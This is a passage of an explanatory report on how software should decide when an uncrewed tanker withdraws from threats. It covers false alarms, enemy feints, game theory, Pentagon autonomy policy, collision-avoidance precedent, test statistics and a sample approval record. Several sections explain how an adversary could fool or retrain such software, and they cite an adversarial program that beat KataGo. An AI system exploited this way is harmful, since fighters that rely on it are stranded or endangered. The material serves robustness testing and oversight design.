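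I find the first answer convincing for a withdrawal decision only while events stay close to what the planners foresaw. A fixed return home easily meets that condition, but the mixed rule meets it less easily, because people chose "any sign of attack" as the trigger while the software decides whether a radar signal qualifies. Software that abandons one fighter to save another may be making a choice that no person considered. A commander who wants to claim control over that choice has to make it before take-off, by ranking the fighters or by forbidding the software to choose between them.

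## Allowing for false alarms and deliberate bluff

Any withdrawal trigger that people choose before take-off, such as a fighter's radar tracking the tanker, will sometimes go off when nobody intends to attack. If this happens often, the tanker will spend much of its time flying away from harmless aircraft, and the fighters it is meant to refuel will go without fuel. An enemy who notices this can set off the trigger on purpose and keep those fighters from refuelling without firing a shot.

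### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose that 1 in 50 close approaches to the tanker is a real attack, and that the software catches 95 per cent of attacks but also flags 10 per cent of harmless approaches. In 1,000 approaches, the software would catch 19 of the 20 attacks and flag 98 of the 980 harmless approaches. Only 19 of the 117 alarms would be real, so about five in six withdrawals would be unnecessary.

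Expecting a figure near 95 per cent is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the event is. Stefan Axelsson warned computer-security researchers about it in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that they still don't appreciate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. By his account, most machine-learning detectors wrongly flag around one harmless event in a hundred, and only a few reach one in a thousand.

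If the enemy adds 9,000 feints to the 1,000 approaches but still makes only 20 attacks, real attacks fall to 1 in 500 approaches. The software still catches 19 of them, but it also raises 998 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are for real attacks. Software that flagged 1 per cent of harmless approaches would only bring that figure back to 16 per cent.

The estimate of nine thousand feints assumes that the software flags a feint no more often than a passing patrol, but a good feint looks like an attack. If the software flags 95 per cent of feints, about 900 would bring the figure down to 2 per cent. If every alarm sends the tanker home for three hours, eight successful feints a day will keep the station empty around the clock.

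The right response depends on how much danger the alarm indicates and how much would be lost by leaving. If hostile aircraft would destroy 60 per cent of tankers that stayed, and an alarm is right 16 per cent of the time, a tanker that stays after an alarm has about a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. That is far above the 2 per cent threshold for routine support, but that threshold assumed that leaving would lose only ten minutes of support. In the jamming example, where the tanker was worth 100 units, a half-hour SLIDE lost 6 units and a trip home lost 36. At a 10 per cent risk, the tanker should therefore move back but not go home, ignoring the risk of the flight itself. Once feints have reduced the danger behind each alarm to about 1 per cent, it should stay where it is.

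### Raising the alarm level

A unit can cut false alarms by making the software wait for stronger evidence, but the software will then miss more attacks. The table compares four invented settings, with 20 real attacks in each column. Every withdrawal is a half-hour SLIDE and counts as a loss of 6, while each missed attack counts as an average loss of 60.

| Setting | Attacks caught | Harmless approaches flagged | Total loss, 1 in 50 real | Total loss, 1 in 500 real |
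|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 10% | 762 | 6,162 |
| Moderate | 80% | 2% | 454 | 1,534 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 689 | 959 |
| Alarm off | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 1,200 |

When 1 in 50 approaches is a real attack, changing from the sensitive to the moderate setting avoids 78 needless withdrawals. It also lets three more attacks through, which on average destroy nearly two tankers. On these numbers the change is worthwhile, though a commander who has just lost two tankers may doubt that.

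With the feints added, the sensitive setting does five times as much harm as switching the alarm off. The strict setting is now the best of the four, but it misses half the real attacks. The feints therefore help the enemy even if the unit responds sensibly by choosing the strict setting.

Raising the alarm level also improves the alarms only up to a limit. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag anyone who matches a certain number of suspicious attributes. Raising that number cuts false flags very quickly at first. Past a certain point, the system also starts to miss real targets, and each flag's reliability improves more slowly or levels off.

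A second source of evidence can do better than a stricter setting. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first but errs independently. If the tanker withdraws only when both raise an alarm, it still responds to 90 per cent of attacks, and if 1 in 50 approaches is a real attack, about 65 per cent of its withdrawals are justified. However, the second check takes time, which matters if the tanker has only two minutes of warning. It also helps much less against feints, because an aircraft that flies exactly like an attacker may set off both sensors.

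### Making each response cheaper

Taiwan has dealt with a similar problem for years. Chinese military aircraft often enter its air defence identification zone, a monitored buffer area around the island. GZERO Media's *Taiwan sounds alarm on Chinese incursions* reports 2,076 incursions in less than a year, a record at the time. Taiwan Security Monitor (2026) gives 255 sorties for September 2026 and 232 for October.

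None of those 487 sorties began an attack, but that doesn't show that the chance of an attack is negligible. If the true rate were 1 in 160 and every sortie were independent, a run of 487 sorties without an attack would still happen about one time in twenty. Sorties flown in groups are not independent, so the evidence is weaker still.

At first Taiwan sent jets to meet every incursion. According to Taiwan News, it later sent slower aircraft when China did, and then switched largely to tracking the intruders with ground-based missile systems. Reuters' *Taiwan says tracks intruding Chinese aircraft with missiles not always scrambling* (2021) reports that the change was meant to save resources. The South China Morning Post's *Taiwanese air force stages drill to intercept mainland planes amid tensions* reports that Taiwan believes China wants to exhaust Taiwanese forces and test how they respond.

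Taiwan kept watching the aircraft but made each response less demanding. A tanker can do the same by answering most alarms with a SLIDE, so that the enemy needs 48 successful feints a day, instead of eight, to keep it off its station. Those flights also use up the enemy's engine life. Reuters cites Ken Allen, a former research director, who puts the life of a Chinese fighter engine at about a quarter of an American one's. Less demanding responses don't make an attack easier to recognise, however, and Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, has worried that so many flights blur the line between peacetime and wartime activity.

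Some false alarms are accidents. In August 2026 NATO sent up four fighters against one drone over Latvia. Mint's *NATO Jet Downs Drone as Concerns Grow Over Russia Threat* reports that Latvia's defence ministry blamed Russian electronic warfare, which often pushes Ukrainian drones off course, while Western officials also accuse Russia of deliberately probing Europe's defences. A unit should try to record accidental and deliberate alarms separately, because an enemy who is bluffing will send more feints if they work, whereas the unit's response won't change how often stray drones arrive.

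### Driving aircraft away without destroying them

Air forces have long used threats to stop an enemy from operating. Mesic and Hamilton (2004) treat combat between aircraft and air defences as a two-player game in *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They point out that paralysing an enemy, so that it decides not to launch any missiles, is a worthwhile goal in itself.

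The war in Ukraine provides examples on both sides. A Ukrainian fighter pilot with the callsign Juice told The War Zone's *A MiG-29 Pilot’s Inside Account Of The Changing Air War Over Ukraine* that Russian crews had to switch off some of their radars once Ukraine had missiles that home in on them, though other Russian systems stayed on. He said Russia's long-range R-37M missile achieved little against Ukrainian tactical jets because their pilots had learned to avoid it. But the missile still disrupted missions, because a pilot can't carry out an air strike while manoeuvring to avoid it. These were real weapons fired at combat aircraft, and the threat worked partly because the pilots knew that ignoring it could kill them.

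The Black Sea flights are a closer match, because they involved uncrewed support aircraft. Sciutto (2023) reports in *New US drone routes over Black Sea ‘definitely limit’ intelligence gathering* that after the collision in March 2023, American drones kept more than 40 nautical miles from the Ukrainian coast, beyond the usual 12-mile limit of national airspace. Russia had already destroyed one drone, so the threat was not pure bluff. Liebermann and Sciutto (2023), in *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision*, quote an official as saying that the aim was "to avoid being too provocative", so the Americans were not simply protecting their aircraft.

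That official already saw "an appetite" to go back to the old routes. Another feared that returning would become harder the longer the drones stayed away. The table of alarm settings leaves out this risk because it is based on the tanker being able to return to its station after half an hour. If the enemy treats the empty station as its own by then, the loss from even a short withdrawal may be far greater than 6.

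### A game of feints and attacks

The arithmetic so far assumes a fixed number of feints, but an enemy chooses the number after seeing how the tanker behaves. A small game shows the effect. On each approach, the attacker decides whether to feign or attack, and the tanker decides whether to stay or SLIDE without knowing which it is. The attacker loses 2 in fuel and wear on a feint, and 20 on an attack because it has to come within reach of the tanker's escort. Apart from those losses, the attacker gains whatever the tanker's side loses.

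| | Tanker stays | Tanker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker feigns | Attacker loses 2; tanker's side loses nothing | Attacker gains 4; tanker's side loses 6 |
| Attacker attacks | Attacker gains 40; tanker's side loses 60 | Attacker loses 14; tanker's side loses 6 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the tanker always leaves, the attacker should feint every time. But if every approach is a feint, the tanker should stay. If the tanker always stays, the attacker should attack, and then the tanker should leave again.

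Suppose instead that the tanker withdraws in response to a fixed share of alarms, chosen at random, and that the attacker has watched it long enough to learn that share.

| Share of alarms on which the tanker leaves | Attacker's average from a feint | Attacker's average from an attack | What the attacker does | Average loss to the tanker's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | −14 | Feigns | 6 |
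| 75% | 2.5 | −0.5 | Feigns | 4.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 7.6 | Attacks | 27.6 |
| 0% | −2 | 40 | Attacks | 60 |

The tanker cuts its loss per approach from 6 to 4.5 by staying a quarter of the time. The attacker knows how often the tanker stays but can't predict its next response, and an attack is still slightly too risky to be worthwhile. If the tanker leaves less than 70 per cent of the time, the attacker switches from feints to attacks and the loss jumps. A commander who varies the response should therefore have the tanker leave well over 70 per cent of the time.

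The attacker's losses matter as much as the tanker's choices. If escorts made the attacker lose 5 on each feint instead of 2, then at 75 per cent the attacker would do better to stay away than to feint or attack. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) also examines what a player loses by deceiving, in a more general model of when one player can mislead another.

All of this depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the attacker values the tanker at 200 instead of 100, an attack is worthwhile even when the tanker leaves 75 per cent of the time, and the average loss to the tanker's side rises to 19.5. Mesic and Hamilton likewise call knowledge of the opponent's real objectives a great advantage. Here a commander without that knowledge should probably accept the feints and SLIDE every time, because varying the response saves only 1.5 per approach and a misjudgement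 could add 13.5 to the loss.

Varying the response also makes the tanker harder to predict for its own side, including the four fighters, which have to plan their fuel. One solution is to choose the responses at random before take-off, for example "leave on the first alarm, stay on the second, leave on the third", and give the list to the fighters. The list is only useful while it stays secret. Another solution is to base the response on something the enemy can't easily see, such as how soon an escort will arrive. This is better than choosing at random, because the tanker then stays when staying is safest.

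### Feints against the escort

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) analyses an attacker who divides a force between two places, one of which matters more. The defender doesn't know which, but gets a signal about where the larger force is going before dividing its own. The model doesn't fit a lone tanker very well, because it always includes a real attack. It fits the tanker's escort fighters better, since they may have to decide which of two approaching groups to meet.

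The attacker's best plan depends on how good the defender's signal is. If it is poor, the attacker always sends most of the force to the preferred target and a small part to the other place as a feint. If it is good, the attacker has to mix two plans, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes using more than half the force as a feint. Otherwise, a defender who knew that the larger group was always the feint would guard against the smaller one. Good sensors should therefore make feints less frequent but larger.

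Feints can still work against good sensors. Once the defender has a good signal of which group is larger, improving it further helps the attacker, because a feint only slightly larger than the real attack is then enough to mislead the defender. When the signal is almost perfect, the defender's best plan is to send three quarters of the force where it points and keep a quarter at the other place. An escort of four would send three fighters towards the larger group and hold one back. The attacker does twice as well against a defender who can see almost nothing, so the escort is still better off with good sensors than with none.

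### Whether a person resists bluff better than software

A person can use information that never appears on the radar. The battle manager may know that the same patrol flies out every morning, or that the enemy has an unusually good reason to attack the tanker because it badly wants to stop tonight's air strike. The software in the example applies the same 95 and 10 per cent in both cases.

But an enemy can also falsify context. In 1944 the Allies wanted Germany to expect an invasion at Calais instead of Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee describe how the Allies invented an army group, using inflatable tanks, coded radio traffic and false reports through enemy agents. The officers of the German high command were experienced and had a great deal of context, but much of it was false. They mistook the Normandy landings for the feint, and nineteen divisions stayed at Calais after the invasion had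 begun.

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford adds players who don't think the game through completely. In many versions of his model, fully rational players exploit them without being fooled. Hendricks and McAfee note that in some versions even a fully rational player is sometimes fooled, because the liar might be one of the simpler players. A battle manager faces a similar difficulty, because an approach that looks too obvious to be a real attack may come from an enemy who isn't being subtle.

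Repeated alarms also tire people. Taiwan's air force had three fatal crashes in 2021. Reuters describes clear pressure from the constant missions, though the crashes may have had other causes. The simulator studies of trust after false alarms did not include an opponent trying to wear the operators down.

Software doesn't tire, and it responds to the thousandth approach exactly as it did to the first. This consistency helps the fighters plan, but it also lets an enemy learn the rule by experiment. If the tanker always leaves when an aircraft comes within a certain distance, and the enemy knows only that the distance is under 100 kilometres, seven approaches are enough to find it to within a kilometre, because each one halves the remaining uncertainty. A human crew's withdrawal distance is harder to find this way because the next shift may react differently.

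Designers could let the software learn from its record of past alarms, but an enemy could then use feints to train it not to withdraw. After thousands of feints, it would estimate that an alarm means a 2 per cent chance of attack, and it would keep the aircraft in place. That estimate would be correct only until the enemy decided to attack. A tired operator who has stopped believing the alarm would also leave the aircraft there.

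The studies above don't settle whether people or software make better withdrawal decisions. The game-theory papers use mathematical players, and the historical cases don't compare people with software. A useful experiment would give people and software the same tanker and sensor data, with a live opposing team that scores points for every needless withdrawal and every tanker it destroys.

Until someone has run such a test, it makes sense to divide the work between software and people by timescale. Software can judge a single approach in seconds and can choose at random, which people do badly. People who are not on shift can review a month of approaches and ask why the enemy is making them. If the number of alarms triples and no attack follows, they should not let the software raise its alarm threshold automatically, because the enemy may be waiting for that.

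## Testing, approving and revising the rule

The threshold at which an aircraft withdraws has to be approved, and it may have to be changed when the enemy changes tactics. A written Pentagon policy specifies who does this for autonomous weapons and what evidence they need. That policy does not cover unarmed tankers, so engineers, manual writers and commanders each hold part of the authority over a tanker's withdrawal rule.

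### What the Pentagon's autonomy directive covers

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how American forces develop and use weapons with autonomous functions. It doesn't apply to "unarmed platforms", crewed or uncrewed, or to any system that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the tanker, the Global Hawk or the Triton. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms".

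The Reaper is harder to classify under the directive, which defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A Reaper whose crew choose every target doesn't meet the definition, and software that turns it for home doesn't select or engage targets, so adding a withdrawal function shouldn't trigger the senior review.

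But the Reaper is still armed, and it probably counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one that engages only targets an operator has selected. If so, the directive's ordinary testing rules would apply. Any change to the system after the first operational tests needs further testing to show that critical safety features still work, and this would include new withdrawal software. All of this is inferred from the directive's wording, which never mentions withdrawal.

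The two functions may also interact. If the software turns the aircraft away while the crew are guiding a missile with a laser, the beam may leave the target and the missile may hit something else. The directive excludes laser-guided munitions themselves, but a test team would still need to try this case.

Weapons that automatically protect deployed uncrewed aircraft don't need senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. If a force fitted the tanker with a gun that shoots down missiles by itself, the directive would require testing and a clear display, but not approval from the three officials. The directive wouldn't apply at all to an unarmed tanker, even though its software could turn the aircraft back and strand four pilots.

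The directive may soon change. Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the 2012 version, found that the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite only slightly changed the wording on armed platforms. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update deadline passed in early September. Later that month, the Washington Post found that the Pentagon had released nothing, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, and no new version seems to have appeared publicly in the next two months.

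CSIS would like the update to treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That definition might cover an unarmed radar or surveillance aircraft that passes targets to others, but probably not a tanker.

Lawmakers and diplomats have also concentrated on the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over military AI and autonomous weapons, with people ultimately responsible for the use of force. At United Nations talks that ended on 4 September, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that AI weapons work predictably and reliably, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays the same Post report. Those talks covered only weapons, although predictability matters just as much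 to fighters planning their fuel around a tanker.

The presidential memorandum is broader. It requires all AI in national security work to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires that no company be able to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor therefore couldn't quietly alter the tanker's threshold in a software update, but the memorandum offers no guidance on choosing that threshold.

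### The rules that apply instead

Several older kinds of approval cover parts of the decision.

| Source of authority | What it settles for the tanker | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness approval | Whether the software can turn the aircraft without breaking it, hitting anything or running out of fuel | Whether it should have turned |
| Flying manual | What the function does, how the crew start or stop it, and what they do if it fails | How much the fuel is worth today |
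| Rules of engagement | When the escort may fire, and so how well it can protect the tanker | When the tanker should go |
| Commander's risk guidance | How much danger is acceptable on this mission | How software should measure that danger |

The threshold belongs in the risk guidance. American air commanders commonly state the acceptable risk for each mission in words such as low, medium or high. An experienced crew can work with that, but software requires a number and the period it covers. Suppose a staff officer translates "medium" as 5 per cent. If the software applies that limit to each ten-minute period, a tanker that stays at the limit for six hours has an 84 per cent chance of being shot down. If the officer meant 5 per cent for the whole flight, the limit for each ten minutes is about 0.14 per cent.

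An airworthiness engineer wouldn't catch this mistake, because the aircraft would fly normally with either figure. The commander might not catch it either, because they approved the word "medium". Whoever approves the rule should therefore see the number, the period and a worked case together.

### Britain and NATO

In Britain, by contrast, Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, sets requirements for dependable AI across defence, whether or not the system carries weapons. It would cover a British uncrewed tanker whose withdrawal software uses machine learning, but it might not cover one that withdraws at a simple fixed threshold, because that might not count as AI.

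British military aviation also has duty holders, named senior people who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. This is close to what a withdrawal rule needs, because one identifiable person has to accept the risk. It is less clear whether a tanker's duty holder would be accountable for a fighter pilot who ditched because the tanker had left, so a withdrawal rule should specify this in writing.

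NATO adopted principles for responsible AI in 2021, and a review board later began work on a certification standard to put them into practice. NATO's most relevant research on machine-readable instructions is older work on C2SIM, a common format in which a headquarters can send orders to simulated units and robots. Research groups under NATO's science organisation helped develop it. An order in this format gives the unit, task, place and time in separate fields, so the receiving software doesn't have to interpret English prose.

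C2SIM was designed for orders rather than limits on risk, but the same method would work for the tanker. The staff could rewrite "Accept more risk while fighters need fuel" as a risk limit of 18 per cent over the next ten minutes, which applies while at least two fighters have asked for fuel and the latest message about them is less than five minutes old. Otherwise a lower limit applies. To fill in the fields, the staff have to decide what happens when the message is six minutes old, which the English sentence leaves open. No format can capture "unless there is a very good reason to stay", so a person must still make that part of the decision.

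### Software that already takes control to save an aircraft

American fighters already carry software that overrides the pilot to prevent a crash. The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) over decades. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. According to Lockheed Martin, flying into the ground had caused about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

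The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it could recover, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any time.

The designers ranked their priorities:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
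3. Avoid collisions.

Saving the aircraft comes last because a system that caused crashes or disrupted low-level attacks would have been worse than none, and pilots would have switched it off. The ranking also explains why the software acts only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The Air Force flew early versions of the software on a research F-16 in the 1980s. Later, test pilots dived at desert and mountains in California to see whether it would recover the aircraft in time. They tested just as carefully for unwanted activations, by flying hard manoeuvres close to the ground while fully in control.

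By the early 2020s the system had saved about a dozen F-16s. In the best-known case, in 2016, a student training in Arizona passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft dived. The software pulled it up as he was regaining consciousness. The Air Force released the cockpit video. Pilots accepted the system partly because they could watch it save someone like themselves, and partly because it almost never took over when they were in control.

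### Where the comparison fails

Auto GCAS can wait until the last second because the terrain is mapped and does not move. An enemy fighter does move, and its pilot may approach only to see how the tanker reacts. With the sensitive alarm in the earlier example, five in six withdrawals were unnecessary even without enemy feints, a rate that would have kept a collision-avoidance system from getting past testing.

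A pull-up also lasts only a few seconds, and then the pilot can carry on with the mission. A tanker that goes home may be away for three hours, and the fighters can't wait that long. Withdrawal necessarily impedes the mission, so the tanker's designers can't promise pilots the freedom from interference that made Auto GCAS acceptable.

Investigators can also check whether a ground-collision avoidance system saved an aircraft. The flight recorder shows the height, speed and dive angle, from which they can calculate that the aircraft would have hit the ground. But if a tanker withdraws and the approaching aircraft then turns back, nobody may learn whether it was going to attack. A withdrawal system could be credited with many saves when the approaching aircraft were all on routine morning patrols.

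The order of priorities still transfers quite well to the tanker. "Do no harm" means that the software mustn't turn while a fighter is connected to the hose or leave without telling anyone. The principle should also cover the pilots who need fuel, which puts their safety above the tanker's. But a strict ranking would keep the tanker on station whenever leaving carried any risk to the fighters, even if an attack on the tanker was certain. The designers can use the ranking for the absolute prohibitions and the calculated threshold for everything else.

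### What a clean test record proves

If the software fails in a fraction *f* of independent trials, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that chance is below 5 per cent and no failures occur in *n* trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is lower than *f*. This requires roughly 3/*f* trials.

| Claim | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
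|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | about 30 | about 46 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Software that only just meets the claim will almost always fail this test. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the rate the claim allows, still has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A programme manager who has budgeted for exactly 3,000 trials will therefore be tempted to find a reason not to count the first failure. The test plan should define what counts as a failure before the trials begin.

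A limit of 1 in 1,000 is only needed for things that should practically never happen, such as a turn while a fighter is connected. Nobody expects the software to miss as few as 1 in 1,000 attacks. The moderate alarm setting in the earlier example catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 2 per cent of harmless approaches, and a much smaller test can check those figures. If the software catches 160 of 200 attacks, the true rate is probably between 74 and 85 per cent. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless approaches, the true rate is probably between 1.3 and 3.1 per cent.

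At the rate in the lost-link example (20 attacks in 10,000 hours on station), real operations would take 1.5 million hours to produce 3,000 attacks. A flight-test team that staged ten approaches a day would need 300 days for the same number, and would have to start again after any important change to the software. Most of the trials will therefore be simulations.

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but they may not be independent. If engineers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with slightly different weather, they have 3,000 runs but perhaps only 30 independent tests. Thirty independent tests without a failure support a claim that the rule fails less than 1 time in 10. The test report should give the number of different situations as well as the number of runs.

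### An enemy outside the simulation

A simulation can measure how often the software fails against the approaches its designers thought of, in the proportions they chose, but an enemy will look for an approach they left out.

Suppose the software fails against only 1 in 10,000 possible patterns of approach. If the testers choose patterns at random, they have a 74 per cent chance of finding no failure in 3,000 trials, in which case they would report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That report would be true, but the software would always fail against an enemy who discovered the bad pattern and used it every time.

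Something similar happened in Go. In a study published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, software that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it played so oddly that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to defend against this style.

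The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and its definition of robustness includes performing outside the intended ones. Three thousand clean trials are evidence that the tanker is reliable, but to test its robustness, the testers need people who are trying to beat it. The Pentagon's directive sets the same standard for weapons, which have to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A unit could voluntarily adopt that standard for an unarmed aircraft.

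Even tests by opposing teams can't prove that the software will resist deception. If five separate teams each spend a month on it and none finds a way to fool it, the chance that a sixth, similar team would succeed could still be as high as 45 per cent. A real enemy may have years, better equipment and a captured aircraft to study. Simulation is much better at exposing bad rules than at certifying good ones, so a unit should value the failures it finds and keep operators ready to handle any it missed.

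NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which resembles letting an aircraft withdraw unless a human vetoes it. In September the Pentagon began reorganising its work on autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office will handle development testing, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A body that has to deploy an aircraft has an interest in the aircraft passing its test, so the opposing team should report to a different body.

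### Fixed rules and learned software in flight

A fixed rule is much easier to test than learned software that turns raw sensor data directly into a decision. Suppose the tanker's rule depends on five levels of danger and four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fighter is connected and whether the link is working. There are 80 combinations, and engineers can check what the software does in every one. They can't test the learned software this way because they can't list everything the sensors might detect.

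Flight tests have shown that learned software can fly an aircraft well. From December 2022, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew learned software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots could have taken over but didn't need to during the dogfights.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter three times, the last time against a real Gripen. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the pilot kept control of the weapons. A Reaper with a separate withdrawal function divides control in much the same way.

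These tests provide little evidence about rare failures. The X-62A programme made 21 test flights in roughly its first ten months and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. Even 21 faultless flights by one unchanged version would only show that its failure rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. The opponents were also taking part in an agreed exercise, and nobody on the ground depended on whether the software withdrew the aircraft.

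The sensible design for the tanker combines learned software with a fixed rule. The software can estimate whether the approaching aircraft is hostile, since that involves recognising patterns in a lot of data. The rule then compares the estimate with the threshold and enforces the prohibitions. Testers can check the rule completely and put most of their effort into the estimate.

A fixed rule can still produce the wrong decision if it relies on a learned estimate. If retraining raises the estimate for a certain approach from 5 to 20 per cent, the tanker will start leaving at a point where it used to stay, even though nobody has changed the threshold. Each new version of the estimating model therefore needs new tests and a new approval. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction with related requirements, in force since September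 2026. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers must record the models, versions and important datasets they used. The instruction covers software across the department, including software for unarmed tankers.

### A worked approval record

The record below is for the hypothetical tanker. All its entries are invented, and most come from the earlier examples.

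| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | One type of tanker, software version 4.2, one named station |
| Threshold | SLIDE for half an hour if the chance of losing the tanker in the next ten minutes passes 6 per cent, or 18 per cent while two fighters need fuel |
| Who chose it | The air component commander set the values of the tanker, the fighters and the support; a named staff officer did the calculation |
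| Who gives the order | The pilot, if there are at least 150 seconds of warning; otherwise the software turns the tanker and informs the pilot |
| Prohibitions | No turn while a fighter is connected; the software first tells the fighter to disconnect |
| Lost link | Continue for up to thirty minutes, but leave on any sign of attack |
| Evidence | No turns while connected in 3,000 independent trials; 160 of 200 staged attacks caught; 20 of 1,000 harmless approaches flagged |
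| Known weakness | One opposing team drove the tanker away with two aircraft approaching from opposite sides |
| Changes in flight | The air battle manager may set the threshold between 2 and 25 per cent for up to twenty minutes; only the air component commander may go higher; the software may not change it |
| Log | Sensor data, risk estimate, threshold and who set it, age of the last fuel message, time of each alert and response, and what happened to the fighters |
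| Expiry | 90 days after signature |

The thresholds use the earlier losses of 6 for a half-hour SLIDE and 16 for two waiting fighters. The total of 22 gives a threshold of 18 per cent because the tanker has to survive to deliver the fuel. If the commander decides that the tanker is worth 200 instead of 100, the staff can see at once which other figures have to change.

The 150 seconds allows for a slow pilot, who needed 142 seconds in the earlier example. Listing the known weakness lets the battle manager recognise when an enemy is trying to exploit it. The log includes the fighters because a record of the tanker's flight alone would show only that it came home safely.

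The directive lists changes that force a new senior review of an approved weapon, if they are large enough to take it outside the original approval. They concern its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets and the enemy's expected countermeasures. With the targets replaced by the aircraft that need support, the same list works for the tanker. The record should turn each item into an event that somebody can recognise:

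- The enemy destroys a tanker, or a fighter has to divert or ditch because one left.
- The number of alarms in a month triples, whether or not an attack follows.
- Engineers change the software, the sensors or the data used for training.
- The tanker moves to a new station or begins to support a different kind of aircraft.
- Intelligence reports a new enemy weapon or tactic.
- The price of the tanker or the time needed to replace it changes sharply.

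A yearly review would be too slow on its own, as the losses of 2026 show. A rule approved in January could have stayed in use through more than nine months of the Iran war before anyone had to review it.

Someone also has to watch for these events. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so a unit can't count on headquarters to notice that a rule is out of date.

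The record should name the person who checks the log each week and a deputy. It should also say which rule applies during a review. If a tanker was lost, the unit might require the pilot's consent for a tanker to stay, rather than to leave, until the review is finished. If a fighter ditched because the tanker had left, the unit might keep the higher threshold and put a second tanker within reach.
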